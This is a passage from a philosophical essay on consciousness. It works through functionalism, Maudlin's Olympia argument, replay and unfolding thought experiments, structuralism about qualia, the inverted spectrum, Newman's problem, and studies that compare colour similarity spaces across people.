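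Chalmers's requirement of separate physical parts settles this case. Neurons A and B are in different places, and an experimenter can silence one with an electrode without touching the other, but agreement has no separate location and can't be changed without changing at least one of the neurons. The usual description is therefore better, but because of a fact about the physical circuit that neither abstract description includes. Functionalists can accept this and still hold that many materials could have the same organisation, but they have to give up the idea that a table of states and transitions is enough to specify the pattern without information about what its variables correspond to.

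A laptop that simulates the two neurons can have the circuit's organisation on Chalmers's definition, because its stored values for A and B depend on each other. But the memory cells that hold these values affect each other only through the processor, which does the same job for every other pair of simulated neurons. A functionalist who requires neurons, or whatever replaces them, to act on one another directly would say that the laptop lacks the right organisation, even though its program is correct. A functionalist who appeals only to causal organisation therefore has to examine how each machine is built, and cannot assume, as computational functionalists do, that running the right program is enough.

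## Whether unused connections and replayed activity matter

The table for neurons A and B has four rows, but no single run uses more than two of them. If an experience consisted in the organisation that the table describes, it would depend partly on what the neurons would have done in situations that did not arise. The redness someone sees when looking at a tomato could then depend on brain connections that carry no signal at the time, and it is hard to see how those connections could affect how the tomato looks.

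Suppose the circuit starts with both neurons off and runs through 00, 11, 00 and 11 while an experimenter records both voltages. The experimenter then resets the circuit and uses an electrode on each neuron to make its voltage follow the recording. Both neurons fire exactly as before, but B no longer responds to changes in A. If someone silenced A at the second step in the free circuit, the state would become 01 and stay there, so B would keep firing. In the driven circuit, B would still turn off at the next step because its electrode follows the recording.

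Replaying the recording changes two things. B no longer depends on A, and the electrodes have replaced the synapses as the cause of each neuron's activity. We need to consider these changes separately, because an experience might require the right causes without depending on what the neurons would have done in other circumstances.

### Maudlin's Olympia

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, asked how little a machine could do while still running a given program. He supposed that running a certain program on a certain input is enough for a toothache, and imagined a machine called Klara that does this. Klara could be made of anything, but Maudlin pictured clockwork. Its memory is a row of water troughs, each either full (1) or empty (0). At each step, Klara checks a trough, then fills it, drains it or leaves it alone, and moves to another.

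Maudlin then built a second machine, Olympia, to do the same work with far less activity:

1. He puts the troughs in the order in which Klara visits them during the toothache run. If Klara returns to a trough, he adds a second one further along and joins the two with a pipe, so that they act as one.
2. He replaces Klara with an arm that travels once from left to right, filling and draining the troughs as Klara would have done. The arm makes the same movements whatever the troughs contain, so it is no more following the program than the driven neurons are following their table.
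3. He gives each trough a float, with a chain that leads to a copy of Klara. A block of wood in the gears keeps each copy frozen at the matching step of the run. If a trough has the wrong water level when the arm arrives, the float moves and the chain pulls out the block. The arm then stops, and that copy of Klara continues the program.

With the copies attached, Olympia responds correctly whatever the troughs contain. During the toothache run, the levels are always right, so no float moves, the chains hang slack, and the copies stay still.

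We can turn the driven neurons into a small Olympia by adding a monitor that removes both electrodes as soon as either neuron deviates from the recording. The synapses would then determine what the neurons do, so all four rows of the table are true of the pair again. As long as nothing disturbs the run, the electrodes stay in place.

Maudlin argued that Olympia makes three principles inconsistent:

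- **Sufficiency:** any machine that runs the program on that input has the toothache.
- **Necessity:** nothing has the toothache unless it is carrying out some nontrivial computation.
- **Supervenience:** two systems with the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences during it, so adding an inert object that affects nothing makes no difference.

Olympia runs the program when the copies are attached, so sufficiency implies that it has a toothache. Without the copies, the arm ignores its input and computes nothing of interest, so necessity implies that Olympia has no toothache. But the same physical events occur in both cases, so supervenience implies that the experiences are the same.

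Because a reader may suspect that removing so much machinery must change something, Maudlin described a smaller change. Someone hangs a thin strip of metal between the gear teeth of each copy, touching nothing. If a chain pulled out the wooden block, the gears would jam on the strip. Olympia no longer has the right alternatives, so the computational theory implies that the toothache has gone. In another version, the chains rust a little with every run. Once they are so weak that they would snap if pulled, the toothache should be missing on the next run, though nothing else about the run has changed.

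One possible response is that the physical activity does differ, because different things would have happened in other circumstances. Maudlin answered that removing pins a pinball never touches changes where the ball would have gone after a different push, but changes nothing that happens on its actual path. He argued similarly that if a perfect scanner found every neuron firing identically during two periods, researchers would infer that the experiences were the same, even if someone had cut a synapse between two silent neurons in the meantime. A computationalist could reasonably reply that one cut changes a brain's organisation only slightly, but this does not help with Olympia, where the metal strips remove nearly all the alternatives.

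Maudlin's argument targets the claim that running a program is enough for consciousness, whatever is or isn't moving inside the machine. It does not assume that clockwork is the wrong material for a mind. He said that, for all he knew, water troughs could have toothaches, and he allowed that a hydraulic brain might be conscious if pulses of water passed between its parts wherever impulses pass between neurons.

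### Bishop's robots

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) imagines a robot, R1, whose program copies the functional organisation of a conscious being. By hypothesis, R1 sees the red square in front of it as bright red. The square stays where it is, so the program always takes the same branch at each decision point. Bishop deletes the unused branches one at a time, leaving a robot, R2, that can only follow that one path. If unused branches matter to experience, the red must fade or disappear somewhere between R1 and R2, yet each deletion removes only code that the robot was not going to run. Bishop concludes that R1 and R2 see the same red.

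Chalmers had objected that R2, unlike R1, is no longer sensitive to its input. Bishop replied by imagining a fault in R1's frame store, the memory that holds the current camera image. If the store is stuck on a red square, R1 will report a red square whatever is in front of it. But its program still reads the same numbers as before the fault, so its experience should not change.

This shows only that an experience doesn't require a working camera, which few people would deny. The unused branches may still matter, because R1's program would respond differently if the frame store held a green square, and R2's would not. Chalmers had made a similar point about people who cannot see, hear or move. Their visual cortex would still respond if something stimulated it, so he moved the boundary of the system inwards and counted that stimulation as the input.

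The two-neuron circuit shows another problem with deleting alternatives. The run that starts at 00 never uses the rows for 01 and 10. Without them, the table contains only the rules that 00 leads to 11 and 11 leads to 00. Two isolated cells that each switch themselves on and off would follow the same rules, so the shortened table no longer specifies that A and B interact. In the actual circuit they do interact during this run, because at 11 each neuron silences the other.

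Bishop went on to claim that any open physical system, such as a rock, would share R2's experiences, because Putnam's mapping gives the rock the same sequence of states. Bishop's deletions do not support this claim, because even after the last of them, the robot's computer still moves itself reliably from each state to the next, whereas the rock warms up only because the sun happens to shine on it. But functionalists are reluctant to give up unused transitions because Chalmers used them to exclude the rock. Klein (2019) likewise connects Maudlin's work with arguments that any sufficiently complex object implements any computation.

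### Replaying a brain

In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) extended the recording to a whole human brain in a thought experiment. They drew on *The Story of a Brain* (1981), in which the philosopher Arnold Zuboff imagined stimulating disconnected neurons at the moments when they would have fired anyway. A participant sees a green light and presses a button to report it while instruments record every spike in every neuron. The experimenters then play the spikes back in three steps and ask after each whether she sees green.

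Replaying recorded neural activity is already partly routine. Researchers have recorded a spike in the giant synapse of a squid and replayed it in the same nerve terminal, with almost no detectable difference in the receiving cell. But the largest electrode array in 2022 had 65,536 channels, fewer than one per million neurons in a human brain.

| Step | What the experimenters do | What follows if she no longer sees green |
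|---|---|---|
| 1 | Force every neuron to repeat its recorded spikes, overriding all other inputs | The same firing can occur with or without the experience |
| 2 | Use light to block every synapse during the replay | Events at the synapses matter, even though they no longer affect any spike |
| 3 | Cut out the visual cortex, keep it alive, and replay the spikes in it and in the rest of the brain | A scalpel matters, although blocking the synapses did not |

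The participant presses the button every time because the replay also drives her motor neurons, so her report isn't evidence that she sees green. Anyone who thinks she sees green after all three steps has no reason to deny that she would still see it if the surgeons kept cutting until her neurons were scattered around the world, each firing on schedule. If the experience survived while the cut cortex stayed in place but not once the surgeons moved it away, the distance between neurons would matter.

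Gidon and colleagues aimed the experiment at the hypothesis that firing causes consciousness, but they pointed out that it also applies to other processes. The recording could include calcium levels, transmitter release, or activity in the glial cells that support neurons. Recording more biological processes therefore does not avoid the problem of the scattered brain.

Someone who thinks that interactions matter can say that the experience is lost at the first step. Gidon and colleagues consider this a drawback, because the firing is identical. But the firing has different causes, since one neuron makes the next one fire during the recording, whereas a controller makes both fire during the replay. Maudlin had already made the same point about Zuboff's brain, where the second neuron would fire whatever the first one did.

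That answer does not work for the experiment in *Does neural computation feel like something?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2025), which simulated a visual cortex of five neurons with two inputs. Green light activates both inputs and all five neurons fire, while red or blue light activates only one input and a single neuron fires. The researchers recorded the response to green and replayed it with a simulated voltage clamp, an amplifier that compares each neuron's voltage with the recording and injects current only to correct a difference.

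When the system received red light during the green replay, the amplifier supplied the missing input and all five neurons fired. When it received green light, the neurons made one another fire through their own synapses, just as they had without the amplifier, and no current flowed because there was nothing to correct. Yet the amplifier would have immediately corrected any disturbance, so the system could now follow only one sequence. If the computation includes the other sequences the system could have followed, the amplifier changed the computation under green light without affecting any of the neurons.

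The idle amplifier removes alternatives that the active parts would otherwise have, whereas Olympia's idle machinery supplies alternatives that the active parts lack. The match is exact only because the neurons are simulated. Real neurons are noisy, so a real clamp would constantly make small corrections.

### Requiring active causes

Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, replied to Maudlin that a machine computes only if its input is an active cause of what it does. Olympia's arm moves the same way whatever the troughs contain, so Olympia isn't computing, even with the copies attached. The contradiction disappears, because the sufficiency principle no longer implies that Olympia has a toothache. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, also defended computational theories, arguing that Maudlin had confused the actual computations with an algorithm for a function.

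Barnes's reply is convincing about Olympia, but it changes the theory. Satisfying a table of states and transitions is no longer enough, because the table does not specify which events cause which on a particular occasion. Maudlin similarly accepted that a mind may need computational structure, as long as the processes active at the time support it directly. He and Barnes disagree mainly about whether such a theory is still computational.

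Colin Klein's 2008 reply appeals to dispositions, which are tendencies that a thing has because of its own makeup. Roughly, a machine computes when its parts exercise the right dispositions, and it does not need extra machinery for inputs that never arrive. The frozen copies of Klara would then contribute nothing to the run. The view also suggests that the five neurons keep their tendencies to affect one another, even though the idle amplifier is set up to prevent those tendencies from showing. Similarly, a wine glass packed in foam is still fragile, although the foam would stop it from breaking.

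Kanai and Ma require the components that carry a system's alternatives to help produce its current state. In their two-variable machine, the register that holds y passes this test, because the machine reads it and writes to it at every step. When they apply the requirement to Olympia, Maudlin's machine, they mistakenly describe the arm as the idle part that could be removed without effect. The arm performs all the activity, and the copies of Klara are idle. Their requirement still gives the result they want if it is applied to the copies.

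Chalmers argued that cognition requires being able to function in more than one way, because a wind-up toy or a videotape could go through the same states as a person without being a cognitive system. This requirement is plausible for intelligence, which is a capacity, but less clearly so for a toothache, which happens at a particular time. Chalmers acknowledged Maudlin's argument in a footnote but left a full answer for another occasion. Maudlin doubted that even intelligence depends on unused alternatives, since moving the metal strips a few centimetres would then make Olympia solve the same problem stupidly instead of intelligently, with the same movements.

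### Lookup tables and unfolded networks

Olympia gets its alternative responses from idle machinery, while a lookup table stores them. For every possible series of inputs, the table holds the output that a person would have given. Very little happens inside the machine, because it only has to find the right entry. With one on/off input per step, a table for runs of 100 steps would need about 10<sup>30</sup> entries just for the complete runs. If only inputs and outputs matter, such a machine would feel whatever the person feels. Chalmers found it troubling that even an infinite lookup table might be as conscious as he was.

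A feedforward network, in which signals travel in only one direction, is a more modest way to separate behaviour from internal organisation. Kanai and Ma's two-register machine is recurrent, meaning that it has loops. Their machine with new components for every step is an unfolded copy of it. Unfolding the two neurons for 1,000 steps would take 2,000 cells.

Adrien Doerig and colleagues used this construction in 2019 to argue against theories that tie consciousness to a particular causal structure regardless of what the system does. The main example is integrated information theory, which holds that a purely feedforward system is not conscious. Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, explain that a feedforward system can reproduce the inputs and outputs of a conscious system with loops, so the structure that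 is supposed to produce consciousness need not accompany any particular behaviour. Experimenters rely on behaviour, such as pressing a button, to learn what someone experiences, so no test of this kind could support the claim that one system is conscious and the other is not.

The unfolding argument concerns what experiments can reveal. It does not show that the two networks have the same experience, because they could differ in experience without differing in behaviour. But it does mean that anyone who claims loops matter needs evidence that does not come from comparing the two networks' behaviour.

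Even the claim that loops matter is ambiguous. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes an algorithm from the more concrete causal structure of the system that runs it. Recurrent processing theory, which links consciousness to feedback in the brain, could require only a loop in the algorithm, or it could require physical parts that constrain one another. An unfolded network has no such physical loop, whatever algorithm it reproduces.

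### Canonical structure

In earlier work, Kanai and Ma had defined functional states in a way that removes an observer's choice of labels. For a state x and a series of future inputs w, let b<sub>x</sub>(w) be the output that the system gives after w. Two states x and y count as the same if

b<sub>x</sub>(w) = b<sub>y</sub>(w) for every possible w.

Merging all the states that count as the same produces the system's canonical structure. Once someone has specified the inputs and outputs, the system's behaviour determines the rest.

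Suppose the two-neuron circuit's only output is whether A is on. The circuit has no changing inputs, so w is just a number of steps. From 00, A's future is 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and from 11 it is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. From 01, A stays off, and from 10 it stays on. The four futures differ, so the canonical structure keeps all four states, even though nobody can observe B.

Suppose a device has four long strips of paper, each printed with one of these sequences, and a pointer that moves along whichever strip someone has chosen. Every position on a strip has one of the same four futures. Merging positions with the same future therefore gives the same canonical structure, but nothing in the device corresponds to B. Any two systems with the same complete input-output behaviour have the same canonical structure, so this structure cannot distinguish a brain from a lookup table with the same behaviour,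 or a recurrent network from an unfolded one that matches it for every input.

Kanai and Ma accept this consequence but think consciousness probably depends on more. Their mechanism-enriched canonical structure includes interventions on a system's internal parts and readings of those parts, separately and together. Two states count as the same only if they would produce the same readings after every permitted intervention followed by every series of inputs. If an experimenter silences B when the circuit is at 11, the circuit moves to 10, and A then stays on. The experimenter cannot do the same to the paper strips, which have no B, or to the unfolded network, which has no lasting part to silence.

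The result depends on which interventions are permitted. An experimenter could imitate keeping B off by keeping a series of cells off in the unfolded network, one for each step. If that counted as a single intervention, the networks would differ less. Kanai and Ma say that a system's own physical organisation has to determine which interventions count, and they leave open whether a lasting component matters to experience. They also claim that the unfolding argument loses its force because it establishes only that the outputs match. It does lose its force against the claim that the networks differ internally, but it still leaves us without a behavioural test of whether that difference affects experience.

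### What each side has to accept

Suppose that the free two-neuron circuit has some experience. Three views of what that experience requires lead to different conclusions about the same sequence of firing.

| How the neurons run | Firing is enough | The whole table must be true | Active causes must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freely | Experience | Experience | Experience |
| Driven by a recording | Experience | None | None |
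| Driven by a recording, with an idle monitor ready to release them | Experience | Experience | None |
| Freely, with an idle clamp ready to correct them | Experience | None | Experience |

Those who think firing is enough for experience have to accept that scattered neurons, each firing on a preset schedule, could together experience green. They also have to give up the idea that experience consists in a pattern of interaction, because these neurons don't interact. Biologists who also require calcium and transmitters face the same result unless they require the neurons to affect one another, which is a requirement about organisation.

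If a machine feels pain only when it satisfies a whole table of state transitions, including transitions it never makes, then a strip of metal that touches nothing could end its toothache. Nobody could discover the change, because the machine would still behave as if it were in pain. Requiring only the right inputs and outputs avoids this problem, but implies that a lookup table can have a toothache.

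Requiring the right active causes avoids the problems raised by the scattered brain and the magical strip of metal, and it seems the most plausible of the three views. It also fits the idea that qualia consist in a pattern of interaction as it occurs in a particular system, rather than in a program that many systems could satisfy. Its defenders still have to explain what "active" means when neurons influence one another by staying silent. At 01, B fires at every step and keeps A off, while A's synapse onto B carries no signal. B can keep firing only because A is silent, but cutting A's synapse would not change B's firing. If that synapse counts as part of the pattern, an idle connection matters after all, and if it doesn't, only B influences A while A stays off.

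## Whether relations alone fix what an experience is like

Even if a brain really has a certain pattern of causal interaction, the pattern may not determine which experience the person has. Another person whose brain has exactly the same pattern might see green where the first sees red. Structuralists about qualia deny that this could happen. They think relations fix an experience's character, much as distances and directions from other towns fix a town's place on a map.

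Structural theories differ over which relations matter. Some describe how the parts of a single experience fit together, and others describe how one experience compares with the rest (Lee-Youngzie, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness*). The philosopher Kristjan Loorits looks for the structure of redness inside the experience of red, while Sascha Fink, Lukas Kob and Holger Lyre look for it in the relations between red and the other colours.

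### Associations below the threshold

Conscious experiences are "complex higher-order patterns in neural activity", according to Loorits (2019), in *Phenomenal Consciousness as a Structure in Our Brains*. His main argument for this appeared earlier. Loorits (2014), in *Structural qualia*, started from three claims that each seem plausible but cannot all be true:

- Natural science can analyse everything it studies in terms of structure and relations.
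- Consciousness has something over and above its structure and relations.
- Natural science can explain consciousness.

Chalmers gives up the hope that traditional science can explain consciousness. Loorits instead gives up the idea that consciousness has anything beyond its structure.

To make this believable, he borrows a hypothesis from Francis Crick and Christof Koch. Each aspect of experience, such as a colour or a direction of movement, has its own group of probably 100 to 1,000 neurons. A person becomes conscious of red when activity in the group for red rises above a threshold. The activity also spreads to many connected groups, which reflect the person's past encounters with red things and, through genes shaped by evolution, those of their ancestors. These groups become slightly more active but stay below their own thresholds, so the person is not conscious of what they stand for.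 Together, though, they are active enough to affect the regions that plan behaviour. The person therefore notices something rich and specific but cannot pick out any of its parts.

Loorits holds that this network of unconscious associations is the redness, and that it seems simple only because the person has no access to its parts. Similarly, wood and stone may seem to a builder to differ in some basic quality, when the difference is in their molecular structure.

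Loorits takes his best example of hidden structure, a note on a guitar, from Dennett. A low note seems at first to have a single, indescribable guitar-like sound. After listening to its overtones one at a time, people can hear the same note as a combination of them. He predicts that a brain-stimulation device could do something similar for colour, by making the associations behind redness conscious. A quale that could not be taken apart in this way would count against his theory.

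The guitar example shows that an experience can have parts that the person having it has not noticed. But each overtone also has a sound of its own, so the example does not show how parts with no felt quality could add up to a whole that has one. Loorits replies that the associations behind redness acquire qualia only when they become conscious. The imagined device would therefore never reveal the parts as they were when they made up the redness. It might also add something new, such as a thought of strawberries, that the person mistakes for part of the original experience.

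Forti (2024), in *Approaching the nature of consciousness through a phenomenal analysis of early vision*, objects that the theory does not explain how a sensation could emerge from a network of neurons. Loorits would answer that if a sensation is nothing but a structure, explaining the structure explains the sensation. That is correct, but the answer works only if a sensation is nothing but a structure.

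### A map made from comparisons

Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021) named their approach neurophenomenal structuralism. They were sympathetic to the idea that an experience's character consists entirely of relations, but they focused on how researchers could use the idea. In *Neurophenomenal structuralism*, Lyre (2022) defends it as a claim about what experience is. He assumes that an experience's place in a structure of possible experiences fully determines its specific character, and that structures in the brain mirror this structure.

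Such a structure is called a quality space, and psychologists can build one from simple comparisons. Suppose someone rates the difference between red and orange as 1, between orange and yellow as 1, and between red and yellow as 2. Three points on a line fit these ratings, with orange in the middle. Suppose they then rate red, yellow, green and blue. Each colour differs by 1 from the next, blue differs by 1 from red, and red and green differ by about 1.4, as do yellow and blue. The corners of a square fit these ratings. A line doesn't, because placing the colours along it in order, 1 apart, would put red and blue 3 apart. With more hues, the points form a circle.

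Colours form a circle when they are arranged by how similar they look, whereas the physical spectrum is a line. Red and violet are at opposite ends of the spectrum, but people judge them to be similar and see purples as lying between them, although no single wavelength of light looks purple. If people also compare how vivid colours are, the circle becomes a disc, and if they compare lightness too, it becomes an irregular solid. The smallest difference people can notice provides a unit of distance. For weights this is about 2 per cent, so people can tell 50 grams from 51 but need 102 grams to notice a change from 100.

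Such a map lets us pick out a colour without saying how it looks. Austen Clark, whom Lyre quotes, suggested that orange is at best "a reddish yellow, equally similar to red as to yellow", and complementary to turquoise. We could then define "red", "yellow" and "turquoise" in the same way, as Lewis did with "pain" and "distress", until only positions and relations were left.

Lyre looks for a homomorphism from brain states to colours, a mapping that preserves relations. If two brain states stand in a certain relation, the colours they map to must stand in a corresponding one. Every colour needs at least one brain state, but several states can map to the same colour, since brains differ and change over time. The theory does not explain what makes a state conscious. A printed colour chart can also preserve the relations among colours, but it presumably has no experiences. Lyre accepts that some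 general mechanism of consciousness is also necessary, and claims only that relations determine which colour a conscious person experiences.

People can distinguish millions of colours but cannot identify them in isolation, which is one reason to think that comparisons come first. Another is that many cells in the visual system respond to the contrast between neighbouring areas rather than to the amount of light in either. Lyre adds that if colour qualities were intrinsic, it would be hard to explain why orange resembles red. But intrinsic properties can explain resemblances. A 10-kilogram stone is more like an 11-kilogram stone than a 50-kilogram one because of the mass each has. A believer in intrinsic qualities can likewise say that colours resemble each other because of the quality each has, and that quality space records how these qualities compare without constituting them.

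Structuralism also implies that changing part of a quality space may change the rest. Lyre accepts that people with red-green colour blindness would experience every colour, including blue, differently from other people. Similarly, as people age and stop hearing the highest pitches, notes that used to sound high would come to sound very high.

This is easier to accept for a gradual change than for a sudden one. Suppose an injury destroys someone's ability to see green while they are looking at a tomato. Their experience of red should change immediately, even though they were not experiencing green. Maudlin's puzzle about idle machinery arises again, because a quality space relates an experience to others that the person is not having. Loorits has less difficulty with the puzzle because, in his account, the relevant associations are slightly active whenever the person sees red.

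### Symmetry and the inverted spectrum

The table for neurons A and B shows why position in a structure alone may not determine a quality. We can swap the names of the neurons, swap "on" and "off", or do both, and the table is still true.

| Relabelling | 00 becomes | 11 becomes | 01 becomes | 10 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 00 | 11 | 01 | 10 |
| Swap A and B | 00 | 11 | 10 | 01 |
| Swap on and off | 11 | 00 | 10 | 01 |
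| Swap both | 11 | 00 | 01 | 10 |

After any of these four relabellings, 00 and 11 still alternate, and 01 and 10 still don't change. Suppose that being in state 01 constituted seeing red and being in state 10 constituted seeing green. The structure has two distinct stable states, but every structural fact about one is also true of the other. We therefore can't tell from a description of the structure which one constitutes seeing red.

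A structuralist could reply that a creature that spent its life in state 01 would have the same experiences as one that spent its life in state 10. Or the structuralist could look for more structure in the larger system. If B controls a muscle and A does not, for example, then 01 and 10 have different effects, and the larger system is not symmetrical. This reply works only if the larger system has such an asymmetry.

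The same problem underlies the inverted spectrum, a version of which John Locke described in the seventeenth century. Fresh grass might look to one person the way a ripe tomato looks to another, and vice versa, although both call grass green. If the colour space were a perfect circle of 12 evenly spaced hues, 24 relabellings would preserve every similarity. One of them, a half turn, swaps each hue with its opposite. The two people could then agree about every comparison and still, it seems, have opposite experiences.

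Real colour space is much less regular. Lyre points out that people can distinguish more shades of red and green than of yellow and blue, and that red can become more saturated than yellow. Someone with inverted colours would therefore compare colours differently from everyone else, and tests could detect the difference.

This makes a hidden inversion in ordinary human beings unlikely, but it doesn't prove that relations constitute the look of red. Sydney Shoemaker argued in 1982 that even if human colour experience has no suitable symmetry, some other creature's might. Lyre agrees that the laws of nature alone do not rule out symmetrical colour spaces, and appeals instead to connections between the senses. For example, dark objects absorb heat better than light ones, so inverting colours would conflict with what people feel when they touch things in the sun.

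Such a conflict would alert someone whose colours changed overnight, but it may not affect someone whose colours were inverted from birth. If black things had always looked to them the way white things look to others, they would have learned that things with that look get hot.

A critic can also imagine an unsystematic inversion, in which orange looks green to someone who sincerely judges it to be between red and yellow. Lyre admits that he cannot exclude this as a bare possibility, though he regards it as excessive metaphysics. The critic would have to accept that this person is wrong about how their own experiences resemble one another and could never find out.

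### Newman's problem

A symmetric structure fits its own states in several ways. Max Newman raised the worse problem that a structure also fits things unrelated to it. Bertrand Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we learn only the structure of the physical world from perception. Newman replied in 1928 that, if so, we know almost nothing about the world except how many things it contains.

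In logic, any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation, so we can define one on a teacup, a shoe, a trumpet and the Moon by pairing the teacup with the shoe, the shoe with the teacup, and the trumpet and the Moon each with itself. This relation has the same structure as the table for the two neurons. There are 24 ways to assign the four objects to the circuit's four states, but because of the table's symmetries they produce only 6 distinct transition graphs, one for each choice of the two objects that alternate. We can define such a relation on any four objects, so the claim that some relation among them has the table's structure implies only that there are four of them. If redness consisted in bare structure, any large enough collection of objects would experience red.

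The usual reply is that only some relations count. Inhibition between A and B is a causal relation that would exist even if nobody had described it, whereas the teacup and the shoe are related only because we put them on a list. Lewis and others call relations of the first kind "natural". Russell gave a version of this reply in a 1928 letter to Newman. He wrote that he had not really meant that only structure was known, because he had always assumed that perceptions and physical things share certain relations in space and time.

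Lyre adopts Russell's answer to explain how a brain can represent the world. When someone taps an arm in two places, one after the other, the skin converts pressure into spikes, so nothing like pressure reaches the brain. But the spikes occur in the same order as the taps, and the two places activate separate nerve fibres. The brain therefore receives some of the spatial and temporal relations themselves, not just a code for them.

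A structuralist about qualia can say, similarly, that redness consists in certain causal relations among neural states. But this position is not purely abstract, because at least one relation has to keep its physical meaning. If we replace "causes" with "stands in some relation or other to", the teacup and the shoe qualify again. The structuralist can still let anything stand in the causal relations, including relays as well as neurons. On this view, redness consists in a pattern of interaction, so a list with the same structure does not qualify.

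### Looking for the colour circle in the brain

If structures in the brain mirror quality spaces, researchers should be able to find the colour circle in neural activity. Lyre's main evidence is an experiment by Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger (2009). They showed eight colours to people in a scanner that measures changes in blood oxygen across small blocks of brain tissue. They used principal component analysis, which finds the few dimensions along which a large set of measurements varies most.

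In V4, a visual area that responds to colour, the two main dimensions of activity placed the eight colours roughly as the colour circle does, with similar colours close together. In V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex, the arrangement did not match the circle. Yet the researchers could identify the colour someone was seeing more accurately from activity in V1 than in V4. An area can therefore contain plenty of information about colours without arranging them as people experience them.

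Later experiments support parts of this picture. *Representation of Cone-Opponent Color Space in Macaque Early Visual Cortices* (2022) used optical imaging of monkeys' brains to identify by computer which of eight hues an animal was seeing, with accuracy above the 12.5 per cent expected by chance. The method worked for V1, V2 and V4. It was more accurate for V4 than for V1, whereas Brouwer and Heeger found the reverse. Hajonides, Nobre and colleagues, in *Decoding visual colour from scalp electroencephalography measurements*, found that colour signals recorded from the human scalp also conform to a graded colour space.

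Newman's problem applies to such results because any eight distinguishable patterns of activity form a circle under some measure of similarity. Brouwer and Heeger's result is informative because they used a standard measure, and it produced the circle in V4 but not in V1. Even so, similarity between two activity patterns is not an interaction between them, since the patterns for red and green don't have to affect each other or even occur together. For the geometry to constitute the look of red, the brain would have to respond to those similarities, and a scanner that averages over huge numbers of neurons can't show whether it does. Lyre acknowledges that brain imaging gives no direct access to the relevant groups of neurons.

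### Matching colours without their names

Researchers comparing two people's quality spaces usually assume that one person's experience of a red patch corresponds to the other's. The inverted spectrum calls that assumption into question. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, avoided the assumption by matching maps of colour without labels.

The researchers recruited 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who reported that they were colour-blind, and checked these reports with a test. Participants rated how different pairs of colours looked. The 93 colours made 4,371 possible pairs, counting each colour paired with itself, but nobody rated more than 162 pairs, so the researchers pooled the ratings. They split 256 participants with typical colour vision into two groups of 128 and made a map for each group. A computer then matched each colour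 in one map to the colour in the other that had the most similar distances to the other colours.

Over 20 random choices of groups, the computer matched a colour with itself 51 per cent of the time on average (1.1 per cent by chance), and the right colour was among its five best matches 94 per cent of the time (5.4 per cent by chance). The map from colour-blind participants did not align with the typical one. In related work, *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2024) reports a matching rate of only 7.53 per cent between the two populations, or 7 of 93 colours. With the labels left on, the two populations' ratings had a correlation of 0.57, so the usual method would have made them look fairly similar.

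The success with typical participants is also evidence that colour space is asymmetrical. If the 93 colours had formed a perfect circle, 186 alignments would have fitted equally well. A computer choosing among them at random would have matched only one colour correctly on average, the same as if it had paired the colours at random.

Kawakita and colleagues treat matching structures as necessary but not sufficient for having the same qualia, so their study doesn't show that people with typical vision see the same red. Kawakita's *Is My "red" Your "red"?*, a workshop version of the study, came close to claiming this by stating that one typical person's red "is indeed" another's from a structural perspective. In the 2025 paper, Kawakita and colleagues call the two reds only relationally equivalent.

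This caution is justified because the method uses only distances, so it cannot detect any difference in quality that leaves the distances unchanged. The ratings may reflect what people know about colours as well as how colours look to them. The 2024 study found that ratings from GPT-4, a language model, also correspond to those of people with typical vision. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen remarks that it does not follow that such models have conscious experiences of colour. He is arguing against research that takes sameness of structure to mean sameness of experience.

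Pooling the ratings is another limitation, because two groups could match well on average even if some individuals in them had unusual colour spaces. One of the researchers said in a University of Tokyo press release that, for this reason, the study did not allow any conclusions about individual differences.

A failed match also doesn't settle what someone sees. Kawakita and colleagues conjecture that people whose structures do not map exactly onto each other must have different experiences. But even groups with typical colour vision matched only about half of their colours at the first attempt. If any colour can look the same to two people only when their structures match exactly, perhaps no two people have ever seen the same red. A structuralist who finds this absurd has to explain how close a match must be for two people to have the same experience, and why.

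### Structure and dynamics

Better maps of colour space would not satisfy Chalmers, who argues that no account of structure could explain what red looks like. His argument has three premises:

1. Physical descriptions of the world describe its structure and dynamics, meaning how things are arranged and how the arrangement changes.
2. From truths about structure and dynamics, we can deduce only further truths about structure and dynamics.
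3. Truths about what experiences are like are not merely truths about structure and dynamics.

If all three are true, nobody could deduce what an experience is like from a complete physical description.

The two-neuron circuit illustrates the second premise. We could use facts about its ions and membranes to work out when each neuron fires, then work out the table, and then deduce that "same" always leads to "same". Each step gives us another arrangement or another way for an arrangement to change, and we seem unlikely to learn how red looks from any number of such steps.

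Under the premise, we can deduce relations within a thing as well as relations between things. A ball's roundness, for example, consists in relations among its parts and does not depend on the ball's relations to other objects. Redness could likewise be intrinsic to an experience as a whole and still consist in relations within it, as Loorits proposes. Chalmers can accept the example, since roundness is obviously a matter of structure, but he would deny that redness is.

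The dispute is therefore mainly about the third premise. Chalmers supports it with cases we seem able to imagine, such as a physical duplicate of a person that has different qualia or none. Loorits answers that redness does not seem structural because the person seeing it has no access to its structure. But this lack of access explains at most why redness seems simple. Many different things could seem simple for the same reason, so it does not explain why this one seems red. Loorits also says that red and green have different networks of associations, and that each quality feels as it does because of its network. That explains why red and green should differ, but it is less obvious why either should look the way it does.

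Structuralists can also admit that nobody could deduce the look of red from a neural description and still claim that the look of red is identical to the structure described. People's concepts limit what they can deduce, but don't determine what an experience consists of. Somebody might have two concepts of the same structure, one from neuroscience and one from having the experience, and be unable to reason from one to the other.

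If redness is physical but we cannot work out its character from the physical facts, the identity seems to be a brute fact. Chalmers thinks that this would make consciousness unlike anything else in science. Someone who knew everything about H<sub>2</sub>O molecules and their surroundings, for example, could work out that they make up the stuff that fills lakes and freezes in winter. Lyre maintains that experiences could not possibly differ without some neural difference, but concedes that he has no argument for this beyond loyalty to a physicalist, scientific outlook. That may be a reasonable basis for research, but it does not refute someone who doubts the identity.

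### What stands in the relations

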